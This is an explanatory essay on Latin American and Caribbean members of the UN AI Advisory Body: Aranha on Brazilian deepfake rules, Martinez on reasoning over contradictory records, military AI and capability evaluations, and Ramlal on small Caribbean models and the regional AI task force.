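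The two starting points can lead to different answers about the convention video. Many viewers knew that Jair Bolsonaro was in prison, and the video itself mentioned it, so they could have guessed that he hadn't recorded the message. If the problem is the risk of deceiving voters, the video may have been fairly harmless. But if voters have a right to hear only what a politician really said, the video infringes that right even when nobody is fooled. A right that broad would be hard to reconcile with satire, and Aranha's vote to confine the deepfake ban to propaganda suggests that she accepts limits to it.

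The main objection to rules of this kind is that they threaten free expression, and the AI bill met the same objection. A 2024 version of the bill listed the systems that recommend content on social networks as high-risk. Opposition senators saw this as a route to censorship, and the Senate removed it before the vote. The electoral court has answered the objection partly through exemptions. Nunes Marques said that deepfakes do not include stylised avatars, drawings and caricatures that don't look real, or technical improvements to picture or sound.

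Exemptions don't help much if people distrust the judge who applies them. Amantéa, in a critical profile in the newspaper *Gazeta do Povo*, describes Aranha's career as a series of political appointments on the left and notes that she publicly declared her vote for Lula in 2022. Aranha wrote the decision that changed the rules of TV Globo's presidential debate in October 2026, which was then cancelled. The profile also reports that in August she ordered Lula's campaign to take down propaganda linking Flávio Bolsonaro to crimes and criminal organisations. One order can't prove that she is impartial, but this one is evidence against the idea that she simply protects the president who appointed her.

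### Aranha and the Advisory Body's human rights principle

The last of the Advisory Body's five guiding principles bases the governance of AI on the UN Charter, human rights law and other commitments that states have already made to each other. According to Box 7 of the final report, this principle drew the strongest support in the consultations. Aranha's defence of voters' rights is consistent with it, but the views of nearly any human rights lawyer would be too, so this is weak evidence that she shaped the principle.

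Aranha's public appearances while she was on the Advisory Body don't settle this either. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists her in its profile *Estela Aranha* as a speaker in a session called "Brussels' Effect 2.0" at its 2024 AI governance conference. The name refers to the tendency of EU rules to become a model for the rest of the world, which is relevant to a Brazilian bill that borrows its risk categories from Europe. She is not on the programme of the G20's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Social Equity and Sustainable Development* (2024), an event held in Brasília on 17 April 2024. Yi Zeng, a Chinese member of the Advisory Body, spoke there, as did Bruno Bioni, who had been on the Senate's commission with her.

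The Brazilian commission's draft went much further than the principle and would have given a person like Ana a claim against her bank, backed by a deadline and a fine. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI complained that nobody answers for "deploying non-explainable AI systems that impact others", but it had no power to create such a claim.

The principle is also too general to decide the hardest cases. Brazil is a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects freedom of expression in Article 19 and genuine elections in Article 25. Flávio Bolsonaro's lawyers could have relied on Article 19 and Aranha on Article 25. Human rights law allows governments to restrict speech if the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate, so both sides could accept the Advisory Body's principle and still disagree about whether taking down a streamed video was necessary.

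## Vanina Martinez and Craig Ramlal on scientific responsibility and local capacity

Vanina Martinez and Craig Ramlal were the two technical researchers among the region's four members. Martinez earned her doctorate at the University of Maryland and did postdoctoral work at Oxford, according to HCSS, a Dutch security think tank. She was an associate professor at the University of Buenos Aires before she became a tenured scientist at the Barcelona institute in 2023. She has also advised the commission on military AI on which Viveros sits, according to the Inter-American Dialogue's *Vanina Martínez*. Porta, Scasserra and Sforzin (2023) write in *Debates globales en Inteligencia Artificial y el rol de Argentina* that Argentina nominated her to the Advisory Body. They wrongly describe her as representing the country there, since members served in a personal capacity.

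### Sound answers from contradictory records

Martinez works on knowledge representation and reasoning, a field that studies how to store facts and rules so that a computer can draw logical conclusions from them. This is difficult with real data, which often contain contradictions.

Suppose a hospital has two records for a patient called Luis. One gives his blood group as A and the other as O. Both list an allergy to penicillin. The database also contains the rule that a person has only one blood group. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the computer could "prove" that Luis is 300 years old. Deleting one of the records at random would avoid this, but a transfusion based on the wrong record might kill him.

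A standard solution is to consider every way of making the database consistent while deleting as little as possible, and to accept only the answers that hold in all of them. Here there are two consistent versions, one in which Luis is group A and one in which he is group O:

- Is he allergic to penicillin? Yes, in both versions.
- Can he receive group O red cells? Yes, in both versions, because people in either group can (leaving aside other factors, such as rhesus type).
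- Can he receive group A red cells? Only in one version, so the computer should not say yes until someone tests his blood.

The hospital gets a safe answer without knowing which record is wrong. But each further conflict of this kind doubles the number of versions, and 30 conflicts produce more than a billion, so researchers look for methods that avoid checking every version.

### What scientists owe, and whether refusing works

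Martínez and her Buenos Aires colleague Ricardo Rodríguez argued in *La I.A., la nueva carrera armamentista y el rol de los científicos* that AI researchers have a special duty to warn society about military uses of their work. The article is undated, but it cites Google's AI principles, so they finished it no earlier than June 2018.

They wanted scientists to avoid the mistake made with atomic energy, when the ethical debate came after the weapon. They also wanted scientists to explain what AI can and cannot do, so that politicians neither dismiss the danger nor treat it as inevitable, and to study how to build ethical limits into AI systems. The article proposes teaching ethics to future developers, doing research with social scientists, and testing a product's social impact before it goes on sale.

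Its most ambitious proposal is a treaty against developing autonomous weapons, policed by an international AI agency within the UN. Martinez and Rodríguez wanted the ban before the weapons became feasible, which they expected within decades. Their reason was that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had let five countries keep their nuclear weapons because they had tested them before it was signed. They also warned that waiting for a precise definition of autonomy would lead to inaction.

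The article's claim that engineers can build AI systems around moral codes is in some tension with its question about how anyone could program a weapon to tell a civilian from a combatant or to judge proportionality. If nobody can, building in moral codes offers little help on the battlefield, and protection has to come mostly from the treaty.

The article's main example of refusal is at Google, where more than 3,000 employees asked the company to abandon Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and to promise never to build technology for war. Google's software analysed drone footage, so Martinez and Rodríguez are inaccurate in describing the project as developing "killer drones". Martinez also spoke when the campaign against such weapons met in Buenos Aires, apparently in February 2020. The participants included a programmer who had left Google over her suspicions about an AI project, according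 to Notife's *Buenos Aires*.

The protest worked at Google, which let the Maven contract lapse, but it did not stop Maven. Palantir later supplied Maven, and the United States used it in the 2026 war on Iran. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

A simple calculation shows why this is likely. Suppose five companies could do a job for an army, and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is only about a third, and with ten companies it falls to about 11%. Refusal can still delay a project, make it more expensive and draw public attention to it, and one company's refusal might encourage another's. But it can't restrain an arms race by itself unless nearly everyone with the skills refuses. Martínez and Rodríguez seem to have understood this, since they welcomed the protest but wrote that action could not be left to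 private initiative or a single group.

### The left-handers who seemed to die young

The article ends with civilian decisions based on biased data and opaque software, which some scientists consider a more urgent problem than killer robots. One example of biased data is a 1991 study of 987 deaths, in which left-handed people had died nine years younger on average than right-handed people. Later work showed that the sample was misleading, probably because schools had forced many older people to switch hands, so few of those who died at 85 counted as left-handed. An insurer that trained its software on these data would overcharge left-handed customers for life insurance.

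Martinez and Rodríguez preferred systems that justify their own decisions. They did not think that publishing the algorithm or its training data would solve this problem, because many systems are too complex for anyone to check that way. Martinez's field could help produce such justifications. In the hospital example, the computer can show which two records disagree, whereas a neural network trained on data from thousands of patients might give the right answer without any reason a doctor could check.

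### A map for judging AI tests

Martinez is the ninth of ten authors of a paper on how to describe tests of what AI systems can do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, divide such a test into seven elements. Suppose a company tells a health ministry that its chatbot is 90% accurate on medical questions. The ministry could ask about each element:

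1. **Target:** Does the test measure recall of facts or the ability to advise patients?
2. **Task:** Did the chatbot choose from a list of answers or write its own, and could the user ask follow-up questions?
3. **Evaluated subject:** Which version did the company test, and could it search the web?
4. **Inputs:** Where did the questions come from, and how were they worded?
5. **Evaluation instance:** What counted as a good answer, and who judged it? An AI judge should not come from the same family of models, because it may favour its own kind.
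6. **Measurement:** Which score did the company use, and what did it compare the chatbot with?
7. **Result analysis:** When does the chatbot fail, and could the result be luck?

The last question matters a lot when a test is short. If the chatbot got 90 of 100 questions right, the usual margin of error gives a range of about 84% to 96%, so a rival that scored 87% might be just as good.

The framework describes existing practice and doesn't prescribe an order of steps. This makes it easy to adopt, but a company could document all seven elements of a test that measures the wrong thing. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a score is evidence of a capability only if the evaluator has a theory of what that capability involves. They found that reported performance can depend heavily on the evaluator's assumptions. The two papers are compatible because the seven questions can reveal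 that a theory is missing, though they can't supply one.

Carro and colleagues also leave out studies of what happens after people start using a system. The ministry would learn how well the chatbot answers questions, but not whether patients get better care.

### Craig Ramlal's case for small Caribbean models

Craig Ramlal studied electrical and computer engineering at the University of the West Indies (UWI) and did part of his training at King Fahd University in Saudi Arabia. He now directs UWI's Artificial Intelligence Innovation Centre at St. Augustine, according to ICT Pulse, a Caribbean technology podcast. He has worked on fault diagnosis for Estonia's electricity grid, led development of UWI's postgraduate degrees in AI, and helped with the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) declaration on autonomous weapons.

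In an interview published in late 2023 by ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, Ramlal called the region "extremely prime" for AI. It has niche industries, such as cocoa, that could combine AI with climate work and tourism, and a regional university that operates on many of the islands. He named three obstacles: too little computing power, too few trained people and public distrust. Many people feared that large companies would take Caribbean data to improve their own products and give nothing back. He suggested earning their trust with a visible, valuable project that created jobs.

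He also expected AI to displace many workers. According to Caribbean Telecommunications Union (2026) slides from April, global services and outsourcing account for about 60,000 jobs, and much of the work is routine customer service and administration. Workers who lose such jobs and get no help to retrain often leave the workforce or the region.

Ramlal set out a more specific plan in ECLAC's *The Caribbean and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He said the region should not try to build very large models, because of the computing power, energy and data they require. His laboratory would instead build small models from scratch, train them on Caribbean data and release them openly. They would run on personal computers or in government data centres. He ruled out adapting commercial models because he wanted the region to own the ones it used.

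If the laboratory trained its own model from scratch, it would need a lot of text. By a common rule of thumb, a model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 20 billion tokens (word fragments), or roughly 150,000 long books. There is probably far less digitised text than that in Caribbean Creoles, so the laboratory would have to add text from elsewhere or accept a much weaker model. Adapting a freely downloadable foreign model would usually cost less and work better, but the region would then depend on someone else's choices about the original training.

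Ramlal's worry about those choices is reasonable. He described image-restoration tools that poorly handle darker skin, religious symbols and the facial features of people from the region. He also thought AI could help preserve cultures, for instance by translating old manuscripts for descendants who no longer speak the language.

The region has lost momentum in AI before. In December 1989 Ramlal's campus hosted the first Caribbean conference on AI, with papers on using rule-based systems to assess hurricane risk and control landslides. Carolyn Seepersad-Bachan, one of the organisers, recalled in the same ECLAC magazine that research funding was hard to get afterwards. The region lacked funding as well as expertise, so training more people won't be enough unless their work is also funded.

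### One framework for fifteen members

In 2023 Ramlal thought that safety and privacy rules should be largely national, but wanted harmonised guiding principles for the region. He acknowledged that such principles are weak because nobody monitors whether governments follow them. He feared that Caribbean governments would act only after AI had harmed them.

Ramlal got a chance to write such principles in July 2025, when the Caribbean Telecommunications Union (2025), an intergovernmental body, launched a Caribbean AI Task Force, which he chaired. The union released the task force's final report at a forum in St. Augustine on 23–24 July 2026, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *Caribbean launches regional AI framework to guide digital future*.

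The Caribbean AI Task Force's *Final Report* (2026) makes seven recommendations. Under these, CARICOM would share data and computing infrastructure, and would set minimum standards for transparency, risk categories and government purchases of AI. Governments would help small businesses adopt existing tools before funding advanced research. They would provide broad training for the public and in-depth training for a few specialists, and try AI on routine paperwork before using it for benefits or policing. The region would develop a joint early-warning system for disasters and take a common position in UN talks on AI.

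The main argument for acting together is scale. Most members have well under a million people, and none can bargain effectively with a global technology company alone. If an AI regulator needed ten specialists at US$100,000 each, Saint Kitts and Nevis, with about 47,000 people, would pay roughly $21 per resident every year. If all 15 members shared an office of 30 specialists, the average cost would be $200,000 per member. Common definitions would also let a company in Barbados sell the same product in Jamaica without meeting conflicting rules.

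The Task Force left governments free to adapt the standards to their own institutions, which is close to Ramlal's position in 2023.

Past experience gives reason to doubt that this will work. CARICOM's leaders approved a plan for a "Single ICT Space" with harmonised laws in February 2017 (Cassimire 2024, *Engaging the Caribbean*). Nine years later, 11 of the 15 members have passed data protection laws, but according to the Task Force, only the Bahamas, Barbados and Jamaica have both a law in force and a working regulator. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines never brought its 2003 law into force.

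The Task Force criticised earlier commitments for lacking budgets and responsible institutions, but it did not provide a costed plan either. It argued that the bodies carrying out the work should decide the costs. That is reasonable, but it leaves the most common cause of failure unaddressed. The mandate had also included model legislation, according to Our Today's *Four Jamaicans appointed to Caribbean AI Task Force*, but the final report provides only strategic direction. The Task Force reports that its interim version helped shape a CARICOM programme on AI with the UN Development Programme for 2026–2030.

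### Foreign rules or basic infrastructure first?

A small state could save even more by adopting foreign rules. Companies that sell in Europe will have to document their high-risk systems once those parts of the EU's AI Act apply, and Grenada could then accept the same documents. Grenada would also avoid asking large companies for special treatment that they might refuse to give so small a market.

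The Caribbean AI Task Force objects to copying foreign rules, which it calls "copy-paste governance", because those rules depend on regulators, money and staff that small states don't have. But two of the three working data protection regimes, in Barbados and Jamaica, draw on the EU's privacy law, so borrowing can work if a government pays for a regulator. The Task Force itself borrows its ethical principles from a UNESCO recommendation that 193 states adopted in 2021.

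Local rules are most useful where foreign tests miss local problems. For example, speech and language models perform worse on Caribbean English and Creoles, so a hurricane hotline could pass every European test and still misunderstand a caller in Castries. The Task Force would require checks across Caribbean languages and dialects before governments use a system. The best policy is probably to accept foreign safety documents and add a few such tests.

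The other objection is that governments should first pay for affordable internet access, reliable power and digital records. Broadband in Latin America and the Caribbean costs more than 5% of average income, against an international target of 2%. The Task Force largely agrees about the order and wants digital identity, data exchange and payments in place before governments rely on AI.

It even describes the region's fragile and costly infrastructure as the basic constraint on all its other recommendations, but says that weak institutions also hold the region back. It cites a 2023 index in which 16 Caribbean countries averaged about 51 points for data and infrastructure but only 33 for government readiness. The index can't show which problem matters more, because the two scores are on different scales. A better reason not to delay the rules is that writing them costs little. The regional regulator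 in the example above would cost $3 million a year, while one World Bank digital project in the eastern Caribbean has a budget of $94 million. Delaying the rules would therefore free up very little money for cables. The infrastructure objection is much stronger against spending on computing centres and home-grown models.

Early warning may be the exception. A project in the Pacific islands spent about $4.8 million between 2021 and 2024 on better weather and disaster warnings for about 2.3 million people, or roughly $2 each. Not all of that money went to AI, but even a modest improvement in warnings could be worth the price in a region with so many hurricanes.

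### The network, the fund and the data framework

Three of the Advisory Body's recommendations were meant to provide the money, computing power and data that Ramlal's plans need. Ramlal told ECLAC in 2024 that he was "very happy" with the final report.

The capacity development network would link centres that share expertise, data and computing power, and offer online courses and fellowships, according to GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI*. The network now exists as the Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, which began work in Geneva on 5 July 2026. Saudi Arabia and Kenya started the initiative, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). The Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026) lists Latin America and the Caribbean among the regions with member institutions.

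The network's weakness is that it depends on what members choose to share. UNGA Guide's *Empowering Nations for Inclusive Prosperity in the Era of AI* describes it as coordinating in-kind contributions from universities, companies and governments. A university might share an online course but keep its scarce processors for its own staff.

The global fund for poorer countries would collect donations from public and private groups. In the Global Digital Compact, governments asked Guterres for voluntary financing options instead of creating the fund. His report of 2 July 2025 aimed to give every country a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. In February 2026 he set a target of $3 billion, as Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reported. More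 than 20 countries had nominated centres for the network by the time he promised to present recommendations soon, according to the Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. The fund therefore appears to have still been a proposal in mid-2026.

For the Caribbean, how the money was divided would matter almost as much as the total. If the 134 countries in the Group of 77, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, divided $3 billion equally, each would get about $22 million. If they divided it by population, Saint Kitts and Nevis would get around $20,000, which might buy one good computer for training small models.

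The data framework was supposed to cover records of where training data came from and template agreements for sharing that data. A Trinidadian archive could use such an agreement to let a company train on its recordings of Creole speech in return for payment or a free copy of the resulting model. This would address the fear Ramlal described in 2023, that companies take Caribbean data and the region gets nothing.

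No separate framework has followed. The nearest equivalent, a Working Group on Data Governance connected to the Compact, covers data in general rather than AI training data. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data hopes the group will work alongside the UN's new AI panel and dialogue.

Better records of where data came from would also help with the bias that worried Martinez. An insurer could see how researchers had chosen those 987 deaths and ask whether older left-handers were missing. But Martinez and Rodríguez had already warned that publishing details of the data would not make a complex system understandable, so the framework would solve only part of their problem.
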